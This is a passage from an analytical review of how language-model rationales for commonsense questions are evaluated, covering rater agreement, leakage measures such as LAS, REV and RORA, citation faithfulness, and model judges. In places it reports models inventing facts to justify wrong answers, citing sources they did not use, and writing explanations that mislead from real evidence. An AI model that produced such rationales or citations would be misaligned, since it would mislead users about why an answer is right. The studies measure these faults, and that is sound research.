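The overall averages are more reliable, because much of the disagreement about individual rationales cancels out over 750 ratings. But only 25 people rated the CSQA rationales. They completed a median of 7 tasks and a mean of about 29, so a few of them must have supplied most of the ratings. If those few rated generously, the average is too high.

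Alpha can also be low when raters mostly agree, as the second example showed. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) notes that alpha is sensitive to how often raters use each category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators of legal texts were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time on every scale, but most items received the same rating, so a related statistic, Cohen's kappa, was uninformative on its own. The ratings of GPT-3.5's rationales did vary. If the standard deviation of 1.27 describes individual ratings, two raters of the same CSQA rationale typically differed by about 1.7 points. This makes it less likely that alpha was low because the rationales were nearly all about equally acceptable, which would have left raters little to agree about. The raw agreement would have helped to settle this, but Mishra and colleagues don't report it alongside alpha.

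They attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the questions. Low agreement is common among crowd-workers. Across the 14 papers that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) re-examined, crowd-workers had an average alpha of only 0.199 with the papers' human coders. Raters can agree more on narrower tasks. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement values between 0.46 and 0.84 for marking or checking the words that justify a label.

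Wiegreffe and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.28 when workers rated the acceptability of GPT-3's explanations, but they made workers pass an exam first and replaced the ratings of anyone whose removal raised alpha substantially. This removes careless workers, and possibly careful ones with unusual standards. Even so, alpha was only 0.05 for the comparison of the filtered explanations with ECQA's, in which workers preferred GPT-3's by 70.1% to 19.9%.

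### Do the correlations describe the rationales or the raters?

For the separate aspects, agreement in the acceptability study was lower still. The table sets it beside the correlations with acceptability.

| Aspect | Correlation, CSQA | Correlation, OBQA | Alpha, CSQA | Alpha, OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Convincingness of the refutation | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
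| Factuality | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Understandability | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Supportiveness | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.50 | 0.74 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Insightfulness | 0.38 | 0.67 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Grammar | 0.33 | 0.62 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Conciseness | 0.09 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

A rater's factuality score thus predicted the same rater's acceptability score for a rationale well, but barely predicted another rater's factuality score for it. If the correlations came from real differences in factuality between the rationales, the raters should have agreed more about which ones were factual. The correlations seem more likely to largely reflect the raters' general impressions, or how generous each rater was.

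The negative alphas for grammar and conciseness fit this explanation. If a strict rater and a lenient rater score the same ten rationales, they differ on every one, even if they rank the rationales identically. Shuffling the scores would sometimes pair two strict ratings, so the shuffled pairs would disagree less than the real ones, and alpha would be negative.

Wiegreffe and colleagues collected acceptability ratings in a separate run from the other attributes, which makes a halo effect less likely. Their correlations with acceptability were far lower: 0.31 for grammar, 0.25 for generality (whether a statement's truth can be judged without its context), 0.22 for support, 0.17 for factuality and 0.05 for new information. But most of the questions they asked raters had yes-or-no answers, which also tends to lower correlations, so the separate run may not explain all of the difference. A better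 test would correlate one person's sufficiency score with another person's acceptability score for the same rationale. Mishra and colleagues have published their data, so this may be possible without a new study.

The correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 almost certainly overstate how much of a rationale's acceptability comes from its sufficiency. Sufficiency may still matter most to readers, because a rationale that fails to justify its answer has an obvious fault, and raters agreed slightly more about sufficiency and the refutation than about most other aspects.

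### Only right answers

In both of their crowd studies, Mishra and colleagues used only questions that QAGNN had answered correctly, and they told raters to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed. Some CSQA questions have several defensible answers, and the design was meant to keep raters' opinions of the answer out of their ratings of the rationale.

Outside the study, readers can't assume that the answer is right. QAGNN answered 321 of the CSQA test questions and 155 of the OBQA ones incorrectly, and someone using the system would see rationales for those answers too, without knowing which answers were wrong. The average rating of 5.83 is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for wrong answers. If raters would have given those rationales 5.8 as well, a high rating doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe the answer. Telling raters to assume that the answer is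 right also removes the most obvious reason to object to a rationale. Mishra and colleagues included wrong answers in their separate trust study, where participants' trust fell.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve a goal such as making a more accurate decision. The acceptability study measured something close to plausibility. Its raters had no decision to make because the instructions had already settled the answer.

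Leaving out wrong answers may also make the rationales for right ones look better than they are. Questions that QAGNN gets right are probably easier than average, and ConceptNet is more likely to contain a useful fact about them. Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that studies of this kind may overestimate the quality of explanations. They had GPT-3 explain the gold answer to every question in their sample, including the half it had answered incorrectly.

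On a scale from −1 to 1, explanations for questions that GPT-3 had got wrong scored lower for supporting the answer (0.3 against 0.7) and for factuality (0.7 against 0.9). But their acceptability score was the same (0.5), which is a reason to doubt that acceptability measures how well an explanation supports the answer.

Experts may be harder to satisfy. In *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, Ch'en, Day and colleagues (2025) asked eight course directors at a medical school to rate GPT-4's rationales for questions they had written. GPT-4 answered 75 of the 80 questions correctly and explained every option. For the other five, the researchers gave it the right answer and asked for new rationales. The directors rated 77.5% of all the sets of rationales as very accurate, but gave lower ratings to those for the five questions GPT-4 first got wrong. Five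 questions is a very small sample, and seeing GPT-4's mistakes in the transcripts may have influenced the directors.

These studies concern explanations of right answers, but Palta and colleagues also tested explanations of wrong ones, without telling raters which answers were right. For each of 50 CSQA questions, they had GPT-4o argue for the gold answer and for one randomly chosen distractor. Five people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5 after reading the argument for it, and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument.

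Adding an argument for a distractor raised its average rating by 0.45, to 2.86, while adding one for a gold answer lowered its average rating by 0.44, to 3.91. The gold answers' lead over the distractors therefore fell from 1.94 points to 1.05. Palta and colleagues suggest that the gold answers' ratings dropped because an argument for something obvious makes people question whether it is obvious.

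GPT-4o also wrote arguments against each answer, and these lowered the gold answers' ratings by 1.08 points. This matters for refutations because a complete rationale for a wrong answer has to include an argument against the right one.

### Newer models and other readers

The more recent preference studies here cover other subjects, mostly with models that are now a generation or more old, and none repeats the ECQA comparison with a 2026 model. They still offer some evidence about what readers respond to.

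In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) analysed existing votes on pairs of model answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Language models scored each answer on 12 attributes, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict the votes from the scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors, though the order varied with the scoring model.

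Correctness could affect these votes because some of the answers were wrong, which Mishra and colleagues had ruled out by design. But plausibility, which Li and colleagues define as sounding right "regardless of truth", predicted the votes about as well as correctness did. Li and colleagues leave open whether the same attributes matter on commonsense questions.

Readers' own reasons suggest that they prefer model-written explanations for their presentation. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 people pairs of articles that each explained why a claim about COVID-19 was false. Professional fact-checkers had written one article in each pair, and GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral had written the other. The researchers chose articles of similar length and didn't mention AI until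 the end. About 62% of the 495 responses favoured the model's article for clarity, for completeness and for persuasiveness.

The readers liked the focus, calm and neutral tone, and professional look of the models' articles, and some found the human articles angry or opinionated. But the models' articles used less evidence and were harder to read, according to automatic measures. The models tended to cite reputable sources, though sometimes incorrectly or for things that didn't exist, and readers took the citations as a sign of professionalism. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the articles were accurate.

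This is almost the same share as GPT-3.5 got against ECQA, but here the human writers were professionals. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians also ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above answers by other physicians. But models don't always do better than professionals. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports a blind comparison on complex medical questions in which physicians rated the human responses higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores were similar. It had only 25 ratings of human responses and 75 of model responses.

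Ratings may also depend on who reads the explanation. In *Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance*, nine fine arts students and three teachers rated DeepSeek-V3's explanations of ten questions that people often get wrong. The students' averages were all 4.46 or higher out of 5, and the teachers' were all 4.23 or lower. With three teachers, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that knowing the subject makes faults easier to spot.

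People's ratings partly reward qualities that have little to do with accuracy. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), people rated the reasoning that models write before answering. Their ratings rose more clearly with consistency, a measure of how well an explanation carries over to other models, than with accuracy. However, the study covered only four combinations of models. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations of recommendations got higher ratings (the correlation between word count and score was 0.458). The highest-rated explanations made claims about the user's preferences and how the recommender worked that could not have been correct.

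## Do the rationales support the answers, and are their facts true?

Crowd-workers' ratings can't establish whether the rationales support the answers or whether their facts are true, because the raters had no sources to consult and barely agreed about which rationales were factual. Researchers have also built automatic tests that detect different defects. A rationale may only restate the answer, give a reason that doesn't imply it, or make a false statement.

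The job question illustrates each defect. CoS-E's rationale, "being employed applying for job", restates the answer. An invented rationale, "Employed people earn a wage", is true but doesn't show that applying for a job leads to employment. Another invented one, "Employers have to hire everyone who applies", is false but would strongly support *being employed* if it were true. A rationale with none of these defects can still support a wrong answer, as a true statement about nervous applicants supports *anxiety and fear*.

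### Label leakage

One way to test whether rationales support the answers is to have a reader, usually another language model, answer the questions with and without them. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that model-written rationales lowered the reader model's accuracy on CSQA from 57.0% to 43.9% when written in the style of CoS-E, and to 44.6% in the style of ECQA. The models that wrote them were given the question but not the gold answer, so their rationales probably often supported a wrong option.

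If the writer knows the answer, the test becomes too easy, because the rationale can give the answer away. A reader who sees "being employed applying for job" will pick *being employed* without following any reasoning. This is called label leakage, since "label" is the machine-learning term for the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak the answer. They don't consider this a fault in itself, since a good explanation of *being employed* will probably mention employment. But leakage makes an explanation that only restates the answer look as useful as one that gives a reason for it.

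### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues' measure, LAS, compares explanations that leak the answer only with each other, and does the same for those that don't. It uses a simulator, which they made by training T5-Base, a small language model, to predict the answers of the model under study, whether or not those answers were right. During training they sometimes hid the question or the explanation so that the simulator learned to use both.

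For each test question, the simulator makes one prediction from the question and explanation together, one from the question alone and one from the explanation alone. If it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is then

LAS₀ = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the leaking explanations

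LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here x is the question with its options, ê is the explanation and ŷ is the model's answer. The term 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from x and ê, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak the answer. For those 80 questions, the simulator gets 60 answers right from the question alone and 78 with the explanation, so LAS₁ is 18/80 = 0.225. For the other 20, it gets 12 right from the question alone and 11 with the explanation, so LAS₀ is −1/20 = −0.05. LAS is the average of the two, 0.0875, or 8.75 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the score would be 17 points, the rise in overall accuracy from 72% to 89%, and all of that gain comes from explanations that leak the answer.

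On CSQA, the human explanations in CoS-E scored 14.73 points. The best model, which wrote an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.32. Another design scored −7.07, so its explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

The small simulator is a rough substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated with the simulator's at only 0.29. They also found leaks in 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as non-leaking. These errors matter because the non-leaking group makes up half of the score, however small the group is. In the worked example, one more correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking questions would raise LAS by 2.5 points.

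Crowd-workers' ratings of the explanations correlated poorly with LAS. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, although the effect was small. Raters may therefore give some credit to explanations that state the answer clearly, regardless of the reasons they give.

### REV and the vacuous rationale

LAS only counts correct predictions, so it can't distinguish a reason from a restatement if both lead the simulator to the same answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much a rationale adds to a vacuous one, which merely combines the question and answer in a sentence. For the job question, the vacuous rationale would be "The result of applying for a job is being employed."

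REV uses two versions of a larger T5 model, both trained to produce the gold answer. One version, g′, receives only the vacuous rationale b, in training as well as in testing. The other, g, receives b and the real rationale r, and its training rationales are human-written. For an answer y,

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

The vacuous sentence contains the answer, but g′ still has to predict which of its words are the answer. Suppose g′ gives *being employed* a probability of 0.4. If the real rationale raises this to 0.8, REV is log 2, or about 0.69. A rationale that only repeats the vacuous sentence should leave the probability at 0.4 and score 0. One that supports another answer might lower it to 0.2 and score −0.69.

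REV gave human rationales from ECQA an average score of 0.79 and those from CoS-E 0.24, which fits the known difference in quality. On ECQA questions, REV also ranked rationales from four sources in the same order as crowd-workers did, while LAS didn't. Chen and colleagues also applied REV to the GPT-3 explanations that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected. REV agreed with people in 80% of cases about whether an explanation supported the gold answer. LAS scored only 35% of the explanations as supporting the answer and gave 56% a score of zero, which doesn't show whether they support it.

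A high REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. When GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote out their reasoning before answering CSQA questions, GPT-3 got 77% right and LaMDA 59%, but their reasoning had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. For each model, the reasoning behind wrong answers scored about as well as the reasoning behind right ones. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, REV can be high for a rationale that supports a wrong answer, and it doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a false rationale such as "Employers have to hire everyone who applies" could score well.

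### A partial repair

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested both measures on altered rationales. They took human rationales from ECQA and from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. For example, the rationale for whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse is that he is a person and people can ride horses. The researchers added a sentence such as "The answer is True" to the human rationales, and also tested that sentence alone and a vacuous rationale. A good measure should score the human rationale about the same with or without the added sentence, and score the other two much lower.

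| Rationale | LAS, StrategyQA | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA | LAS, ECQA | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

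LAS scored the vacuous rationales above the human ones on both datasets. It was undefined where every rationale leaked the answer, because it needs an average over non-leaking rationales and there were none. REV worked well on ECQA, but on StrategyQA the bare answer scored highest. For a yes-or-no question, a vacuous sentence such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" nearly gives away the answer, so a real rationale has little to add. REV also scored GPT-4's StrategyQA rationales below those of Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model, although people strongly preferred GPT-4's.

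RORA, the replacement that Jiang and colleagues propose, first uses a very simple model to find the words that give away the answer. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, which teaches it to ignore the words that changed. The score is how much the rest of the rationale raises the log-probability of the right answer. RORA's scores for individual StrategyQA rationales correlated at 0.36 with people's judgements, compared with 0.05 for REV.

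RORA largely fixes the leakage problem. On ECQA questions, though, a vacuous rationale still scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 that RORA gave to CoS-E's human explanations. The small gap may be due as much to weaknesses in CoS-E's explanations as to weaknesses in RORA. Jiang and colleagues also state that RORA doesn't address whether a rationale is factual.

### False statements that support the answer

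A rationale's facts are easiest to check when the question supplies all the relevant ones. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, generated puzzles, each with a list of statements and a question. One list includes "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the question is who hangs out with a student. Software could check whether an explanation matched the list, which they called factuality, and whether it implied the model's answer, which they called consistency.

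They tested several OpenAI models, which gave their explanation either before or after the answer. The last column below gives the share of puzzles where a factual explanation came with a right answer or a non-factual explanation with a wrong one.

| Model and order | Right answers | Factual | Implies the answer | Factuality matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
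| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

When InstructGPT answered first, its explanations nearly always implied its answer, but only about half of them were factual. When its answer was wrong, it usually made up a fact that would have made the answer right. When it explained first, its explanations were more often factual but less often implied its answer.

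Both faults also appeared with real texts. According to one text, the chapters of a Japanese comic filled 24 volumes, but InstructGPT gave the number as 64 in both its explanation and its answer. In another case, it correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, but concluded that Atzerodt was older.

Ye and Durrett used the invented facts to improve accuracy on all their tasks. If a false explanation usually means a wrong answer, a system can treat it as a warning. The warning is probably less useful for CSQA. Wrong answers to Ye and Durrett's puzzles have no true statements to support them, but most CSQA distractors have a true fact in their favour, so a model can justify choosing *anxiety and fear*, for example, without inventing anything.

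Commonsense claims are also hard to check. One of Ye and Durrett's tasks was to decide whether a sentence followed from a description of an everyday scene. They didn't report factuality for it because the explanations often relied on commonsense knowledge that was hard to judge true or false. Many refutations in CSQA rationales, such as the claim that the floor is the most common place for a bean bag chair, are hard to judge for the same reason.

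The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models get facts wrong. They may be more relevant to the pipeline of Mishra and colleagues, which also fixes the answer before the explanation begins and uses the model that came just after text-davinci-002.

### One claim at a time

A single verdict on a whole rationale can miss a false sentence among true ones. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) therefore divides a rationale into atomic, individually verifiable claims and checks each one. It focuses on forecasting, where researchers often test models on past events whose outcomes may be in the training data. The method estimates the earliest date on which people knew or could have derived each claim. If that date is later than the supposed forecast, the claim contains leaked knowledge.

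This kind of leakage is unrelated to giving away the answer, and a leaked claim may well be true. Checking truth would also require dividing the text into claims, but with a reliable source of facts instead of the dates.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, tested support one step at a time. Large Qwen3 models judged whether claims from social media were real or fake, and wrote rationales that often had more than ten steps. For each step, the researchers calculated

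Δ = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without the step)

where x is the claim, E is the whole rationale, ŷ is the verdict and P is the probability that a language model assigns to that verdict. A positive Δ means that the step makes the verdict more probable.

Even when the verdict was correct, an average of 42.85% of the steps had a negative Δ. Most values were close to zero, though, so many of these steps were probably irrelevant rather than harmful. A step can also have a Δ near zero because another step makes the same point. The share was almost the same for wrong verdicts, 41.55%, so it wouldn't help much to identify them.

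Wang and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of steps that could support the verdict about as well as the full rationale. Only 12.9% of the correct rationales needed four steps or fewer. But their printed criterion multiplies a negative log-probability by 0.99, so the selected steps must make the verdict slightly more probable than the full rationale does. This strictness may partly explain why so few rationales passed.

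Longer rationales weren't better supported. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b tends to write many steps, but in nearly half of its rationales, almost every step had a negative Δ. The researchers found that such models check so many details that they are more likely to flag something as suspicious and label a true claim fake.

Neither study reports how many claims in a rationale are false. For CSQA rationales, the remaining evidence on factuality is the crowd-workers' impressions and the grounding check by Mishra and colleagues. The grounding check treats every ConceptNet fact as true, including "restaurant generally causes bill".

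### Does a citation show where an answer came from?

Chatbots with web search also offer links as support for their claims. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement.

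Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and searched for a matching page afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. It can also lead to incorrect citations, such as a page about Berlin's nightlife cited because it contains the word "Berlin". The researchers report that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were unfaithful.

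Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages and had it cite one after every sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, they counted it as post-rationalized.

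In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three question sets with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a fourth set with web passages. Three versions of the model with further search training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall.

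These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the original study used a much larger model and, according to Khan and Bhuyan, lacked a control to show how often a model would cite the passage without the added words. Without that control, a high citation rate can be mistaken for an effect of the added words. In one variant, the researchers added the words to a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of the altered runs, compared with 100% of the unaltered ones.

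The test is debatable. After the change, the cartoon summary contains words that partly support the claim, so there is some justification for citing it. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, because the model could have answered from memory and cited the right article anyway.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test that changes the fact itself. In the Berlin example, researchers would replace "Berlin" with "Hamburg" in every passage and title, then ask again. If the model answers "Hamburg", it used the passages, and if it still answers "Berlin", it relied on memory. The method discards cases where the model gives both answers or neither. The test can still mislead, because a model might use a passage that agrees with its memory but reject one that contradicts it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that outputs alone can't show whether a model used the passages,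 and instead intervenes on the model's internal activity to find the components that influence its citations.

A correct citation is useful to readers who only want to know whether a claim is true, even if the model never used the cited page. Faithfulness matters more when readers can't easily judge the page. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical documents as examples, because checking whether one supports a statement can take expert knowledge.

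### Real evidence that points the wrong way

A rationale can also cite relevant evidence but misinterpret it. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, studied this in explanations of scam messages. They trained a classifier to detect scams and used a standard attribution method to find the words that most affected its classification. GPT-5.2 then wrote explanations that cited these words as signs of either a scam or something harmless.

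One message says the recipient's bank account has been suspended and asks them to update their account information immediately. The accurate explanation calls the urgency and the request common phishing tactics. The misleading one cites the same details but says they may reflect "a routine banking security procedure". Banks do suspend accounts, so the explanation can mislead without saying anything outright false.

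In the study, 28 people rated explanations of 18 messages on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for explanations that cited the classifier's evidence without any special style.

| Rating | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Reasoning support | 3.92 | 3.14 |
| Perceived grounding in evidence | 3.89 | 3.66 |

People found the misleading explanations much less helpful but almost as well grounded. In a paired comparison, helpfulness fell by 1.41 points and perceived grounding by 0.39. The drop in perceived grounding wasn't statistically significant, but with so few participants, the true drop could be almost a full point.

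An and colleagues call this a "grounding illusion", which may be too strong. Raters judged whether the explanation referred to specific details in the message, and the misleading explanations did, so a high rating was reasonable. The result is better read as a reason not to use such a question to judge whether an explanation is trustworthy. The ratings also didn't show which explanations used the classifier's evidence, since accurate explanations written without it scored 3.96 for grounding, slightly more than those written with it.

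The lower helpfulness ratings may make people look more alert than they would be in practice. The rating question asked how well the explanation helped the user understand "why the message is risky", which told participants that the message was risky. Someone who receives the same message and explanation without that hint could find the harmless interpretation more convincing.

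## Can language models judge rationales in place of people?

Language models can do part of the rating, mainly answering questions about what a rationale contains, such as which option it supports. They are less reliable at noticing false statements and small differences in quality, and a rationale can change how they judge the answer it accompanies. Researchers call a model in this role a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge".

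### Why researchers use model judges

Human ratings are expensive. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained 704 versions of two fairly small language models to label pairs of texts and explain the labels, then ran them on 19 datasets. People rated explanations from only 13 of these versions, on three of the datasets, and this still took 468 crowd-workers.

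Careful raters are also hard to find. To build a collection of rated commonsense explanations, Brassard (2025, *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*) tested about 700 crowd-workers and kept 28. The 28 workers rated 3,500 explanations on eight criteria, with five people per explanation, for a total of 140,000 ratings.

Another reason to use a model judge is that people often disagree. The alphas for acceptability were 0.12 and 0.15. A model usually gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt twice, but the verdict may be wrong both times.

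Disagreement among people also makes a judge harder to validate. The average of three acceptability ratings for a CSQA rationale had an estimated reliability of 0.29. Even a judge whose scores matched the average rating of a very large crowd would correlate with those three-person averages at only about √0.29 = 0.54. A low correlation can therefore result from disagreement among the raters as well as from errors in the judge's scores.

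### Setting up and validating a judge

A judge's prompt contains the question, the options, the rationale, and a list of criteria with the labels the judge may choose from. Brassard compared several versions, including a short list of criteria and a word-for-word copy of the human raters' guidelines. Most models did best with the copied guidelines. The temperature was zero, and software extracted the labels from the judge's reply. Occasionally a judge returned a label that wasn't on the list, such as "Somewhat" for a yes-or-no criterion.

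The explanations were for CSQA and for BCOPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and effects. Some came from CoS-E and ECQA, and others from GPT-3.5 or newly hired crowd-workers. Brassard validated the judges mainly by replacing a random human rater with the judge to see whether agreement fell, and by correlating the judge's labels with the majority vote of the five people. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

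| Criterion | Alpha, people only | Alpha, GPT-4o replacing one person | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Contrast between the options | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.896 |
| Relevance | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.750 |
| Overall quality | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| New information | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.714 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.457 |
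| Factuality | 0.399 | 0.441 | 0.688 |
| Writing | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.611 |

In the first test, GPT-4o agrees with the raters about as much as another person would. In the second, its ratings are close to the majority's on some criteria but not on unnecessary information.

These explanations were probably easier to rank than those a researcher would usually want to compare. Their average quality ranged from 1.9 out of 5 for CoS-E to 4.3 for the crowd-written BCOPA explanations. A judge can get a high correlation on such a mixture by separating nonsense from sensible text. The 250 CSQA rationales from GPT-3.5 that Mishra and colleagues had people rate were much more alike.

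The correlation of 0.688 for factuality needs even more caution. The majority called only 4% of the explanations non-factual, while another 10% contained no facts to judge. Much of the correlation may therefore come from recognizing explanations without facts, which is a different skill from spotting false ones.

The high correlation for contrast also means only that a judge can tell when a refutation is present, not necessarily whether it is any good. One ECQA explanation claims that the seats in a soccer stadium aren't in rows and that "Movies is not a place". The human raters correctly labelled it as contrastive and non-factual.

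Brassard also tried adding a judge to a smaller group of people. With two people and a judge, the vote correlated at 0.83 with the original five-person majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the three people's votes were part of that majority. Adding a judge to three or four people made almost no difference.

### Edits that a judge should notice

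Correlations don't show whether a judge responds to the right features of a text, so Brassard also edited explanations. One edit negated the claim that blowing air can extinguish a candle flame. Others removed information, added irrelevant sentences or deleted the refutation. Brassard kept the 540 pairs of original and edited explanations for which people's rating of the targeted criterion changed, and checked whether the judge's rating changed too.

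GPT-4, the better of the two judges in this test, changed its factuality rating for only 61% of the factual edits. People had noticed the edits it missed, and many of those were as obvious as the one about the candle. GPT-4 changed its writing rating for 33% of the edits that improved the writing, but for 49% of those that added irrelevant sentences.

A judge's ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Brassard reworded or rearranged the prompt for GPT-3.5 without changing the explanations or the criteria. On average, 31.1% of its overall ratings changed, and 45.8% changed when the question and explanation came before the instructions instead of after them. Both judges are older models, so these percentages may not hold for current ones, but the same tests would work on any judge.

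### Four automatic scores compared with people

Yang and colleagues studied explanations for tasks such as deciding whether one text follows from another. Three people judged whether each of 1,560 explanations justified its label, and the researchers compared these ratings with four automatic scores.

The Acceptability score had the highest correlation with people's judgments, 0.484. It comes from a version of Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter trained on explanations for a similar task, not from a general-purpose model prompted to judge. The other three scores came from language models that their developers had fine-tuned to write a critique and give a rating. Themis had a correlation of 0.387 and Auto-J 0.123. TigerScore had a correlation of −0.219, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a higher TigerScore is better, so this could be weak agreement or weak disagreement.

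A correlation of 0.484 is useful for finding very poor explanations but much less useful for ranking good ones. The same model came last of the 13 whether ranked by people, the Acceptability score or Themis. But the model that people ranked third came ninth by the Acceptability score and eleventh by Themis.

People rated only explanations of correct predictions, so these correlations don't show how well the scores work when the prediction is wrong. Yang and colleagues also found that high Acceptability scores tended to go with correct predictions. This is partly because they always gave the scorer the gold label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction supported a different label from the one in the scorer's input. Someone using the system on a new question would have no gold label to supply.

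### Small differences between good explanations

Language models did worse as judges in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Forty-eight people rated explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at full precision and in three quantized versions. Three judge models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, then rated the same sample for trustworthiness and coherence.

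None of the correlations between the judges' ratings and people's ratings was statistically significant. The highest was 0.51, for DeepSeek-R1's trustworthiness ratings. But the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of just 12 averages, one for each version of the model, and with 12 points a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

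People's average trustworthiness ratings for the 12 versions ranged from 2.55 to 3.51 out of 5, while DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 4.21 to 5.00. DeepSeek-R1 gave five versions a perfect 5.00, including one that people rated only 2.98 on average. Quantization lowered people's ratings by an average of 0.37 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 0.09. Most of DeepSeek-R1's ratings were so close to the maximum that they had little room to show a difference.

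DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely about trustworthiness, with a correlation of 0.86. But agreement between judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people, since two models can share the same bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

### Changing only the rationale

Many systems have one model answer a question and another, the verifier, check the answer. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested what a rationale contributes to this check. They used 400 multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers and rationales and was also the main verifier. As verifier, it received the passages and the proposed answer, and returned a final answer and a verdict on whether the output was supported.

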